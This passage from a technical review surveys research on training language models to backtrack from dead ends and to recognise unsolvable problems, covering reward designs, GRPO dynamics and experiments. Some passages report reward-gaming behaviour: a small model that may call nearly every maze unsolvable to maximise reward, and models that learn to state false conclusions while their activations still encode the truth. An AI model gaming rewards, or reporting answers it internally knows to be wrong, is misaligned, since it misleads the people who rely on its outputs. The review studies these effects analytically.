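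The toy model also has no memory. Wei and Kim show that if an outside program keeps it from travelling along the same edge twice in the same direction, the SFT model's search time falls to order W × K × L, which for ten links is 150, against 30 for the RLVR model. Most of the exponential gap therefore comes from repeating the same failure. Unlike the toy model, a language model can look back at what it has written and return to an earlier step in one sentence, without retracing every move in between.

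Finally, the toy model learns each state separately. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training it on forward moves will also change what it does in situations the examples never covered. It might learn something useful there, or it might learn never to backtrack.

### Where to go back to

In Wei and Kim's graph the right place to return to is always the fork. In most problems, finding it is a skill in itself, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make it central to a theory they call the Diligent Learner. They prove that a model can learn to solve problems by searching, even from a collection of correct solutions only, if two conditions hold:

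- Given a correct partial solution, the model can learn to write a correct next step with at least some fixed probability, γ.
- Given a chain of steps that has gone wrong and run on long enough, the model can learn to return to the latest point from which a solution is still possible.

The first condition is modest, because γ can be well below 1. If γ is one half, a model that doesn't backtrack would get an 18-step solution right about once in 262,000 attempts. With good backtracking, their bound guarantees a success rate of at least 80% with no more than 209 returns, if the model tries up to 12 continuations at each point and gives up on any chain that reaches 20 entries.

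The second condition is much more demanding. In the same example, the basic proof requires the model to choose the exact return point more than 99.9% of the time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua relax this requirement by separating two kinds of mistake. If the model goes back too little, it is still in a dead end but can backtrack again, so the search can succeed even if this happens fairly often. If it goes back too far, it discards correct work, which they compare to landing on a chute in Chutes and Ladders, and doing so repeatedly can keep it from ever finishing. A model that is unsure how far to return should therefore err toward going back too little.

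Always going back a single step is also a poor rule. If the first step was wrong and ten two-way choices followed it, a search that retreats one level at a time may have to try all 1,024 combinations of those choices before it reconsiders the first step. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the depth-first version of Tree of Thoughts, which always returns to the parent state, can need exponentially many states for this reason. Some constraint solvers avoid this by jumping back several levels. One method is conflict-driven clause learning, which *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) describes as tracing a contradiction to the decision responsible for it.

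Another of their examples shows why hindsight is useful. The task is to find the path with the lowest total weight through a graph with two parallel rows, only one of which ends at an exit. The correct first move depends on a pattern in the input that standard training would need exponentially many updates to learn. After that, the model only has to follow the zero-weight edges. A model trained with SFT soon learns to do this, but its first move is still a guess, which is right about half the time. If ten such graphs follow one another, it gets through all of them about once in 1,024 attempts. But reaching the end of the wrong row immediately shows that the first move in that graph was wrong, and the model can correct it by going back to the start of that graph and taking the other row.

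Plain reinforcement learning may not teach a model to backtrack. If a model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts and GRPO compares 16 attempts at a time, all 16 will fail in about 98% of the groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Wei and Kim's model does learn to backtrack from reward alone, but its attempts run until they succeed. When attempts have a limit and nearly all of them fail, there is almost no successful backtracking to reinforce.

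The Diligent Learner avoids this problem by working backwards from a known solution. It removes the last step and has the model propose several replacements. Those that lead to a valid answer become SFT examples of how to continue, and those that fail become examples of backtracking to the last correct step. The procedure then removes two steps, then three, each time using what the model has already learned to search the remainder. This trains the model to backtrack from its own mistakes, which may differ from its teacher's.

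### What the theory takes for granted

All of this depends on a reliable validator that can tell whether a completed chain of reasoning is sound and its answer correct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, and that a model can learn to do it. A short program is enough to check a solution to the Game of 24 or a Sudoku. For an argument in ordinary language, a validator that accepts flawed reasoning would teach the model to stop at wrong answers, and one that rejects sound reasoning would teach it to abandon good ones.

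Even a perfect validator judges only finished solutions, so the training procedure has to infer from its verdicts which partial solutions are hopeless. It searches onward from a step for a limited time and treats the step as a failure if it finds no solution. In the proof this is safe, because the model has already learned to find any solution that exists within the limit. In practice the search will sometimes miss a solution, and training will then teach the model to reject a step that could have led to one. An exhaustive solver would remove this risk, but only for problems small enough to search completely.

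The first condition is also open to question. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured γ on logic-circuit reconstruction tasks that get harder with each step. γ fell faster than linearly with depth in small models but held up better in frontier models. The theory requires γ to stay above some fixed level, so a small model may fail on long problems however well it backtracks.

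Backtracking also requires the model to try a different step after it returns to an earlier point. The Diligent Learner deletes a failed branch before trying again. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend this because the model would otherwise have to continue from a context full of failed attempts, unlike anything in its training. But with no record of the failed branch, only chance makes the next attempt different. If the model assigns a high probability to one wrong step, it is likely to return to the right place and take that step again.

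Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that their results still need testing on natural problems. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, have since built the method into a working system for small models.

### Dead ends in real mazes

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Wei and Kim's prediction in actual language models. They trained two open models from 2025, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-8B, to solve mazes of up to 9 by 9 cells by writing the moves left, right, up or down. They first used SFT on 30,000 program-generated solutions, then RLVR on another 12,000 mazes. The reward depended on reaching the goal and giving the answer in a readable format. It had no length penalty, but attempts were limited to 1,500 tokens.

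To test backtracking, Saha and colleagues placed each model at 2,500 dead ends, where it could reach the goal only by reversing its last move. They measured the probability the model assigned to the reversing move.

| Model | Mean probability after SFT | After RLVR | Dead ends with zero probability after SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.065 | 0.169 | 476 | 357 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.007 | 0.154 | 2,422 | 1,824 |

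The models almost never backtracked after training on correct solutions, but they began to do it much more often after RLVR, without being shown how. The theory predicts a change in this direction. The cap on length was evidently enough for them to learn backtracking, as Wei and Kim had expected.

Even after RLVR, though, both models turned back less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from choosing among the four moves at random. The mean for Qwen3-8B is also misleading, because its probability of turning back was still zero at 73% of the dead ends and averaged about 57% at the others. SmolLM3-3B had a low probability at nearly every dead end.

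Qwen3-8B's figure after SFT is so low that SFT may have discouraged backtracking as well as failing to teach it. In Wei and Kim's graph, the backward moves keep their earlier probabilities. Qwen3-8B, however, seems to have learned from thousands of solutions that a move never reverses the one before it, and to have applied this even where it needed to backtrack. The experiment can't confirm this, because the move symbols were new to both models and there was no earlier behaviour to compare with. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, because the RLVR models had more training, and Saha and colleagues did not include a model that received further SFT on solutions containing backtracking.

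Turning back more often was only a small part of solving mazes. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 7.6% after SFT to 13.0% after RLVR. When Saha and colleagues prevented it from walking into walls, the SFT model did much better than the RLVR model, with a success rate of 62.6% compared with 39.2%. Most of the SFT model's failures had therefore involved illegal moves, much like the rule-breaking steps that separated Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from its correct ones on logic puzzles. However, the restriction also helps with backtracking, because the only legal move in a dead end is back. The model has to turn around whether or not it has recognized the dead end.

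The reversal in the ranking points to a drawback of RLVR, which is that the trained model explored less. Over 1,000 attempts at each of 50 mazes, it concentrated its visits on fewer cells, and the entropy of the visits, a measure of how widely they spread, fell from 2.34 to 1.81. The drop was smaller for SmolLM3-3B. Exploration also fell in mathematics. Saha and colleagues sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions and used a language model to group those that made the same point. After RLVR, Qwen3-8B produced about two fewer distinct continuations per partial solution, and Gemma 3 12B about eight fewer.

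RLVR did make the models better at recovering in mathematics. When the researchers inserted a step from an unrelated problem, Qwen3-8B still reached the right answer in 13.2% of cases, up from 7.7%. This is weaker evidence about backtracking than the maze results, because a model can ignore an irrelevant step without recognizing that its own approach has failed.

The loss of variety matters because backtracking helps only if the model then tries something different. RLVR improved the second of the Diligent Learner's conditions and may have weakened the first, at least in states where the model's most likely continuation is wrong.

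The zeros in the table are also a problem for reinforcement learning. After SFT, Qwen3-8B assigned zero probability to the reversing move at 97% of the dead ends, so there was nothing to strengthen there. Where RLVR did raise the probability above zero, the improvement must have carried over from other dead ends where the model had occasionally turned back. SFT could give reinforcement learning some backtracking to strengthen, which is one reason to combine them, but only if the SFT examples include failures and show the model turning back.

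## Rewarding a model for recognising unsolvable problems

Training can also include problems that have no solution and reward the model for saying so. Language models rarely do this unprompted. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents built on language models recognised that no plan was possible in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable planning tasks (8.9%). At least 13 of the 32 came from a single task, in which no robot gripper could ever pick up a ball. The agents wrongly judged a solvable task to be unsolvable once in 1,440 attempts.

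Peng and colleagues trained models to recognise unsolvable problems, using a dataset called UnsolvableQA and a version of GRPO called UnsolvableRL. After the training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, recognised 87.5% of unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%. Its accuracy on solvable problems also rose, from 43.4% to 69.4%, but most of that increase did not come from training on the unsolvable problems.

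### How to make a problem unsolvable

UnsolvableQA has 637 training problems, 289 of them unsolvable, and 899 test problems. For the Game of 24, a generator draws random numbers from 1 to 13 and keeps the sets that exhaustive search proves unsolvable.

The graph problems ask for a route that visits every point exactly once, and in one version also returns to the start. Peng and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of logical conditions. Each variable stands for a statement of the form "point v comes i-th in the route". The conditions require that every position has one point, that every point has one position, and that an edge joins each point to the next. The solver either finds an assignment, which gives a route, or proves that none exists. The generator makes graphs unsolvable by building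 in an obstacle, such as a bottleneck or a disconnected part, so a model might learn to spot these obstacles without learning to search.

To make an unsolvable maze, a program takes a solvable one, finds every route from the start to the exit, puts a wall at a junction that all the routes share, and searches again to confirm that no route remains. The blocked maze looks much like an open one, so a model may have to go a long way in before it can tell the difference. The dataset also includes unsolvable versions of Hitori, a puzzle about shading cells in a number grid. A constraint solver confirms that these have no valid shading.

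The proofs do not extend to competition mathematics. For problems from the AIME, an American high-school contest, a language model (DeepSeek-Reasoner) solves the original, plans a contradiction, and writes a new problem around it. In one example from the paper, N is the greatest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, so N is 5694. The task is to split N into 5 and 694 and add them, which gives 699. But the problem also requires N and the sum to leave the same remainder when divided by 7, and the remainders are 3 and 6. A model has to do nearly all the work of the original problem before it can find this contradiction, and a sensible person might ignore the extra condition and answer 699.

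Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then looks for the contradiction. If it doesn't find one, it receives the plan and judges again, and may then simply agree with the plan. Peng and colleagues checked the test problems by hand, but relied on DeepSeek-R1's judgment for the 32 unsolvable AIME problems in the training set.

If a problem labelled unsolvable still has an answer, training on it rewards the model for wrongly rejecting it. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used a similar procedure, in which OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote competition problems to make them unanswerable. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample and judged 86.93% of the rewrites correct. For GPT-4o's rewrites, the figure was only 66.78%, often because the problems still had an answer. The reviewers' agreement was only moderate, even after they had discussed their differences.

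### The rewards

UnsolvableRL scores each attempt as follows:

- A correct answer to a solvable problem earns 1, and so does the verdict "unsolvable" on an unsolvable one.
- A wrong answer earns 0.
- Calling a solvable problem unsolvable earns −0.5.
- Replying that the problem is beyond the model's capabilities earns λ(τ − β), where β is the share of the group's attempts that are correct, τ is a target for that share, and λ sets the size of the term.

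Suppose the model makes four attempts at a solvable problem. One is right, two are wrong and one is a false rejection, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −0.5. Their mean is 0.125 and their standard deviation is about 0.545. The advantages are therefore about 1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15, so training pushes against the false rejection five times as hard as against each wrong answer. Without the penalty, all three failures would have the same advantage, −0.58.

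The last reward is for problems that have a solution the model can't find. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem "unsolvable" in this sense when a model fails it in all 64 attempts. About 7% of 2,000 competition problems were unsolvable for Qwen3-1.7B, and GRPO could learn almost nothing from them because every attempt received a reward of zero. With the calibration term, an attempt in which the model admits it can't solve such a problem gets a higher reward than one in which it guesses, so training can reinforce the admission.

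The target τ starts at 0.4 and rises steadily, and would reach 1 at step 400. If λ is 1, admitting defeat earns a higher reward than an average attempt when the success rate β is below τ ÷ 2. This threshold is 20% at the start and 44% at step 320, where Peng and colleagues stopped training. The rising target made little difference to the overall result. Qwen3-4B ended with 66.1% solvable accuracy and a 90.6% detection rate with τ fixed at 0.4, compared with 69.4% and 87.5% with the rising target.

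The instructions allow the model to answer "unsolvable", so that some attempts contain this answer and GRPO can reinforce it. Before training, Qwen3-4B detected 17% of the unsolvable Game of 24 puzzles. If every attempt at an unsolvable puzzle had this 17% chance of success, about 89% of groups of 12 attempts, the size used in training, would contain at least one correct answer.

### When it pays to declare a problem unsolvable

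Peng and colleagues justify the penalty by comparing average rewards. Let p be the probability that the problem is unsolvable, given what the model has worked out so far. Let ε be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the problem is solvable, and ρ the reward for a false rejection. Then the two choices earn, on average:

- attempting an answer: (1 − p) × ε
- declaring the problem unsolvable: p + (1 − p) × ρ

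Declaring it unsolvable pays better when

p > (ε − ρ) ÷ (1 + ε − ρ)

If ε is 0.6 and ρ is −0.5, the threshold is 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 52%. Without the penalty it is 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%, so the model would do best to reject some problems that are probably solvable by its own estimate.

A larger penalty raises the threshold further. At −2, the model in this example should reject a problem only if it is at least 72% likely to be unsolvable. When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 40 steps with a penalty of −2, the detection rate was 69.4%, compared with 75.8% at −0.5, and accuracy on solvable problems was 47.9%, compared with 47.0%. The effect may be this small partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so penalties of −0.5 and −2 give identical advantages in a group that contains only wrong answers and false rejections.

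About 45% of the training problems are unsolvable. By the same arithmetic, without a penalty, a model that can't tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones earns more reward by calling every problem unsolvable than by attempting them all, unless it can solve at least 83% of the solvable ones. The penalty lowers this threshold to 33%. Judging by test-set accuracy, Qwen3-4B started above the lower threshold, at 43.4%, and Qwen3-1.7B started below it, at 23.0%.

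The maze results may show this effect. After training, Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the solvable test mazes but detected 95.2% of the easy unsolvable ones and 79.0% of the hard ones. A model could get these scores by calling nearly every maze unsolvable. If it never finds the exit, doing so would also maximise its reward, because 37% of the training mazes have no way through. Results on the easy mazes were similar before training, when the model solved 0% of the solvable ones and detected 85.6% of the unsolvable ones. Peng and colleagues do not report how often their models rejected solvable problems, so each detection rate has to be read alongside accuracy on the solvable versions of the same puzzle.

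These thresholds are only a guide to what GRPO will do. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested how well comparing average rewards predicts the outcome of training. In their experiments, one verdict earned a fixed reward without proof, and the honest alternative earned a reward only if a program accepted the evidence for it. Across seven conditions, the model never ended up abandoning the honest alternative in runs where that alternative had a higher average reward at the start. However, they left out the division by the standard deviation, which UnsolvableRL includes and which they calculate would shift the threshold.

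### Paying only for a proof

With a threshold of 52%, UnsolvableRL rewards good guesses. A model that gives up after trying ten routes through a graph earns the same reward as one that proves there is no route.

Bottman and Oblomkov describe a stricter reward, given only for valid proofs. They asked models whether a fact follows from a set of facts and rules. A model can prove that it doesn't follow by listing everything that does, and a program can check that the list is complete and doesn't contain the fact. After they trained Qwen2.5-3B, from 2024, with this reward, the share of its lists that passed the check rose from 66% to 77% on problems that needed three levels of reasoning. Throughout this kind of training, the model gave the right verdict on at least 90% of the facts that did not follow.

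This could work for mazes, where the proof is a list of every cell the solver can reach from the start. It is less practical for the graph problems, because nobody knows a short proof that works for every graph without a route.

When no program can check a proof, the reward can still depend on the model's explanation of why a problem is unsolvable. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions, about 30% of which lacked the information needed to answer them. Replying "I don't know" to one of these received a reward of 0.3, and correctly naming what was missing added 0.7. The same reply to an answerable question received −1. If a model has a 60% chance of answering an answerable question correctly, a refusal without an explanation has a higher expected reward than an answer only when the model puts the chance that the question is unanswerable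 above 84%. With a correct explanation, the threshold falls to 62%. However, another language model has to judge the explanation, and it can be wrong.

### Where the 26-point gain came from

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on solvable problems rose from 43.4% to 69.4% after 320 steps of reinforcement learning on puzzles much like those in the test. Mazes make up two of the seven test categories and account for 64% of the gain. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 96.5% on easy mazes and from 67.9% to 69.6% on the AIME problems.

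Peng and colleagues separated the effects by training versions of the model for 120 steps with and without unsolvable problems, and with and without the penalty. Training on solvable problems alone, without the penalty, raised accuracy to 57.7%, accounting for 14.3 of the 26 points gained. Adding unsolvable problems raised it to 60.6%, and also adding the penalty raised it to 62.6%. The remaining 6.8 points came with another 200 steps of the full method, for which there is no matching run on solvable problems alone.

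The effect of the unsolvable problems also depends on the penalty. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for training on solvable problems only and the second for training on both kinds.

| Model, after 120 steps | Solvable accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no penalty | 57.7% → 60.6% | 62.6% → 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, with penalty | 65.2% → 62.6% | 44.4% → 81.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no penalty | 22.2% → 21.6% | 68.8% → 85.0% |
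| Qwen3-1.7B, with penalty | 26.5% → 24.2% | 4.2% → 74.2% |

Adding unsolvable problems greatly improved detection every time, but it lowered accuracy on solvable problems in three of the four comparisons. These changes in accuracy are small, and each figure comes from one training run, so they could be due to chance. The penalty raised accuracy on solvable problems by 2.0 to 7.5 points in all four comparisons that isolate its effect, so it is more likely than the unsolvable data to have improved problem-solving.

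A distilled version of Llama3-8B, a 2024 model, gave a similar result. Its detection rate was 4.1% after training on solvable problems without the penalty and 46.3% after the full method, while its accuracy on solvable problems was almost the same, at 39.6% and 40.1%.

These results can also be read more favourably. The runs had the same number of steps, so if the batches were also the same size, a model trained on both kinds of problem had only about 55% as much practice on solvable ones as a model trained on those alone. It still solved about as many. The unsolvable problems may have taught something that made up for the lost practice, or the extra practice may have added little by then. A run with as many solvable problems as the mixed run, but no unsolvable ones, would help to separate these explanations.

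### How the penalty wiped out detection

The most striking result in the table is that Qwen3-1.7B detected only 4.2% of unsolvable problems after training with the penalty but without any such problems. During that training, the answer "unsolvable" was always wrong and could only earn −0.5, so the model could get a higher reward by avoiding it. When tested on unsolvable problems, it gave false answers instead.

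GRPO makes this worse on problems that the model can't solve. Suppose three attempts at a solvable maze give wrong routes and the fourth calls the maze unsolvable. Without the penalty, all four earn 0 and the model learns nothing. With it, the false rejection earns −0.5 instead of 0, which gives it an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong route an advantage of 0.58, so training reinforces the wrong routes. Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the test mazes, so most of its maze groups were probably like this, and its detection rate on both sets of mazes fell to zero.

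The penalty lowered Qwen3-4B's detection rate less, from 62.6% to 44.4%. Most of the difference came from the Game of 24, where the rate fell from 92.0% to 12.5%. The model solved 90.5% of the solvable Game of 24 puzzles, so it was clearly able to search, but it had mostly stopped reporting when a search failed.

Bottman and Oblomkov produced the reverse of this collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a 2024 model, to judge whether short Python functions were correct or had a bug, and in one run they used only functions with bugs. The share of correct functions that the model judged correct fell from 80% before training to zero after 30 steps. Their measurements on a logic task suggest an explanation. A training update on one kind of problem initially shifted the verdict on the other kind by about as much, as if the model had a single inclination towards one verdict. The model needs to train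 on both kinds of problem to learn to tell them apart.

Detection can collapse even without the penalty. The Llama model's detection rate fell from 34.6% to 4.1% when it was trained on solvable problems with no penalty, presumably because correct answers earned a reward of 1 and displaced all other responses. The same training raised detection in the two Qwen models, from 38.8% to 62.6% and from 41.7% to 68.8%. This contradicts the claim by Peng and colleagues that models cannot learn detection without unsolvable training data. Better searching may have helped, since a model that can search a small puzzle thoroughly can more easily notice that nothing works.

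### Puzzles outside the training set

Peng and colleagues also tested the final models on two puzzles that were not in the training data. One was Zebra Logic, the puzzle about houses and their occupants. The other was the 8-Puzzle, in which the player slides tiles into order on a three-by-three grid.

| Model and puzzle | Solvable accuracy, before → after | Detection rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
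| Qwen3-4B, Zebra Logic | 2.0% → 8.8% | 69.0% → 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, 8-Puzzle | 21.6% → 26.4% | 0.0% → 15.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Zebra Logic | 9.0% → 5.3% | 36.0% → 47.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8-Puzzle | 0.8% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 1.0% |

For Qwen3-4B, all four figures improved, so something carried over to new puzzles, though it is hard to say what. On Zebra Logic, the model detected 87.0% of unsolvable puzzles but solved only 8.8% of solvable ones. A model that had only become more likely to reject puzzles could have a similar detection rate. The results for Qwen3-1.7B seem to fit this explanation even better, because its detection improved while its accuracy on solvable puzzles fell. The comparison is also with the original models rather than models trained only on solvable problems, so it can't show that the unsolvable data caused the improvements.

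The 8-Puzzle is a harder test of detection. Half of all arrangements can't reach the goal, and the short proof that an arrangement is unsolvable depends on whether the number of tile swaps needed is odd or even. A model that doesn't know this proof would have to search 181,440 arrangements to be certain, so it isn't surprising that practice with mazes and graphs helped so little.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

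Other researchers have rewarded models for declining to answer, regardless of whether an answer exists. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance q of being right, the average reward for answering is 2q − 1, so it should answer when q is above 50%.

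This reward needs no label for unsolvable problems, but it doesn't distinguish problems the model can't solve from problems that have no solution. A model that can't find a way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, although one exists, earns 0 for "I don't know", the same as it earns on 1, 1, 1 and 1, which is a dead end. Admitting ignorance is right in both cases.

With access to retrieved documents, Llama3.1-8B, from 2024, gave wrong answers to 43.5% of questions in a factual benchmark before the training and 19.4% after it. Correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A reward that treated "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer produced more correct answers, 60.3%, but also 39.5% wrong ones, because the model almost stopped abstaining. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining and found that, as expected, the model abstained more often when the reward was higher. It abstained on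 15.4% of questions at a reward of −0.5, where a model should answer if it is more than 25% sure, on 24.0% at 0, and on 33.7% at 0.5, where it should be 75% sure.

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their own problems with TruthRL's reward and got 57.0% solvable accuracy and a 62.1% detection rate, almost the same as their run on solvable problems without the penalty (57.7% and 62.6%). They argue that TruthRL refuses too much, and for Qwen3-1.7B they compare its average score of 39.0% with 45.5% for their own method. But in their detailed results, 45.5% is the score of the run with neither unsolvable problems nor the penalty. The version with both scored 49.2% after 120 steps, so their method still scored higher than TruthRL.

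Shi and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model less likely to decline unanswerable questions, an effect they call a "hallucination tax". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) declined 30% of the unanswerable questions in one set of word problems before training on mathematics, and 8% afterwards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

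Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with their unanswerable rewrites. A correct answer or an appropriate refusal earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0, with no penalty for refusing an answerable question. On a test set of similar rewrites, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 90% of questions, up from 2% after ordinary training. The training also carried over to unanswerable factual questions, where refusals rose from 9% to 99%. But that set contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

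Accuracy on answerable mathematics is a useful check on the claim that training on unsolvable problems improves reasoning. Across four models and five tests, accuracy fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, stayed the same in five and rose in one. Most losses were below five percentage points, but they grew when the researchers used more unanswerable problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, a share close to that in UnsolvableQA, average accuracy was about 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and 25% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 55% and 36% when all the problems had answers.

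Unlike dead ends, these rewrites can have solutions. One describes a row of consecutive positive whole numbers with one number erased, gives the average of the rest as 35 7/17, and asks for the erased number. The original problem stated that the row began with 1, which makes the answer 7. Without that condition, 21, 37 and 40 are also possible. After ordinary training, a model answered 37, which is correct if the row runs from 27 to 44. A thorough search would have found all four solutions. The model's mistake was to assume a condition that the problem didn't contain, and learning to avoid that mistake gives it no practice in recognising that every continuation fails.

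### Is this the same skill as leaving a dead end?

UnsolvableQA's puzzles are closer to the right kind of practice because they have too many constraints rather than too few. But there are several reasons to doubt that a model trained on them will recognise when its own work has reached an unsolvable state.

UnsolvableRL rewards only the final verdict, so the reward is the same whether the model recognises an impossible maze after 500 tokens or 30,000, even though most of the benefit of noticing a dead end comes from noticing it early. The average response became longer during training. That may be appropriate for a model that must be sure before it gives up on a whole problem, but a model that backtracks has to leave a bad branch while it still has tokens to try another. Rewarding detection also gives the model no practice in choosing which earlier step to return to.

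A model's ability to detect unsolvable problems can also differ from its ability to solve solvable ones. On the test set, the final Qwen3-4B detected slightly more of the unsolvable problems than Google's Gemini 3 (87.5% to 84.1%), but solved far fewer of the solvable ones (69.4% to 97.4%). In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a set of planning problems in Bangla, the accuracy of GPT-6 Luna's plans fell from 96.0% on easy problems to 69.0% on hard ones, while models' ability to recognise impossible requests fell less. Some impossible requests are easy to recognise from a single conflict, such as a budget that is too small, but a valid plan has to satisfy every condition.

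The training may also change a model's stated answers more than its internal representation of whether a problem is solvable. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained two simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven models while they worked on mathematics problems. One predicted whether the problem was actually unsolvable, and the other whether the model's text would treat it as unsolvable. When the researchers added a hint that the problem might have no solution, only the second prediction changed in 34.6% of cases for Gemma 4 31B (2026), and only the first in 6.6%. Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar after reinforcement learning. Their models had learned to claim that facts followed from the rules when they didn't, but a classifier fitted before the training could still identify from the models' activations which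 facts followed.

If UnsolvableRL works in the same way, much of its gain in detection comes from teaching the model to report unsolvability it could already recognise. That might still help with backtracking, since a model is probably more likely to try another approach after writing "this cannot work". But if it did help, accuracy on solvable problems in the ablation should have improved more clearly than it did.

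The best evidence that detecting dead ends and recognising unsolvable problems are connected comes from training a model on the first and testing it on the second. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained the 2024 model Llama-3-8B on complete search trees for the Game of 24, with every dead end marked. The model proposes several next steps from a state and marks each as promising or dead, and a program then has it expand the promising ones. It solved every solvable test puzzle. On 100 unsolvable puzzles, the search ended without a solution 97 times, although the training did not aim to teach this. Models trained only on correct solutions, or with GRPO, gave false answers every time.

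The connection may depend largely on the program. Kim and colleagues trained another model on the same kind of search, failures included, but had it write the whole search as one continuous text. That model solved 47% of the solvable puzzles and deliberately rejected none of the unsolvable ones. In the tree version, the model judges one state at a time, while the program tracks the open branches and stops when none are left. A reasoning model working alone has to do all of this in its chain of thought.

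## Training on dead-end states and failed branches

A model can learn to label whole puzzles unsolvable without practising how to abandon a failing approach to a solvable one. A more direct way to teach this is to include dead ends and failed branches in the training examples, along with how to recover from them. Researchers have tried this since 2024, and accuracy usually rises, sometimes by a lot. It is less clear that the dead ends cause the improvement, because most of the failures in these experiments are broken rules rather than dead ends, and the trained models often improve without backtracking much.

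### Written searches and corrected mistakes

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on complete records of searches, including wrong turns. The task was Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target changes from puzzle to puzzle. A program looked for solutions using 12 strategies, all variants of depth-first search or breadth-first search, which examines the states on one level before going deeper. The program recorded each state it visited and each move to a different branch, and these records became the training data.

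A model with 250 million parameters trained on 500,000 of these search records solved 51.3% of new puzzles. An identical model trained on direct solutions to the same puzzles solved 25.7%. Only 57% of the recorded searches had reached a solution, although every puzzle had one.

Much of this gap probably comes from the number of tries. A puzzle counted as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the output, so the search model could work through many states while the other model had a single attempt. This is a real benefit of search, but it is weak evidence of recognising dead ends. The program that produced the records dropped states that looked unpromising by a rough estimate, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target, without establishing that they were dead ends. It sometimes dropped the solution as a result, and a model that imitates such a search also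 learns its false rejections.

Further training on its own successful searches let the model solve about 36% of a sample of training puzzles on which the program had failed, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, inserted small mistakes into otherwise correct solutions to computer-generated school mathematics problems. Each step in a solution names a quantity and then computes it. The typical mistake is to name a quantity before computing the numbers it depends on. In the training text, the marker [BACK] comes after the premature quantity, followed by a step that is possible.

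Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on this text. The hardest test problems took 23 operations, while the training problems took at most 15. On these hardest problems, a model trained without mistakes reached 78% accuracy, and one trained with a mistake inserted at about half of the steps reached 94%. Both models saw the same amount of text, so the one trained on mistakes saw fewer problems. Models trained this way rarely repeated such mistakes when solving problems. Even when a fifth of the steps in the training text began with an error, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation.

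Ye and colleagues also tested whether detecting mistakes would be enough. A small classifier, reading the activations of a model that had seen only correct solutions, could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. A program then deleted each step that the classifier flagged and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. This raised the model's accuracy only from 78% to 80%, and they conclude that correcting errors is a different skill from detecting them. But their results also suggest that better detection might have been enough. When the model had actually named a quantity by mistake, its activations revealed this only about 60% of the time, and replacing the classifier with a perfect detector raised the model's accuracy much more.

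The skill was hard to add after the original training. Fine-tuning a finished model on corrected mistakes with LoRA, a lightweight method that trains a small set of added weights, barely improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Updating all the weights worked, but it took as much text as the original training.

These mistakes are not dead ends, because the model can find them by checking what it has already computed. [BACK] also comes so soon after each mistake that the model never has to decide how far back to go.

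### Marking a bad step

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, applied a similar idea to existing open models and called it self-backtracking. Half of their training examples are complete solutions. Each of the others contains the beginning of a correct solution, then one bad step, and ends with a backtrack marker.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to make 62 from 2, 10, 39 and 45. The solution is 45 − 39 = 6, then 10 × 6 = 60, then 2 + 60 = 62. The matching failure starts with the same step, then wrongly uses the 39 again in 39 + 6 = 45, and ends with the marker.

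Training minimises the sum of three terms, each averaged over its examples:

loss = − log p(solution | puzzle) − log p(good steps | puzzle) − log p(marker | puzzle, good steps, bad step)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the text before the bar, given the text after it. No term rewards the model for writing the bad step, so it learns to respond to such a step without learning to produce it.

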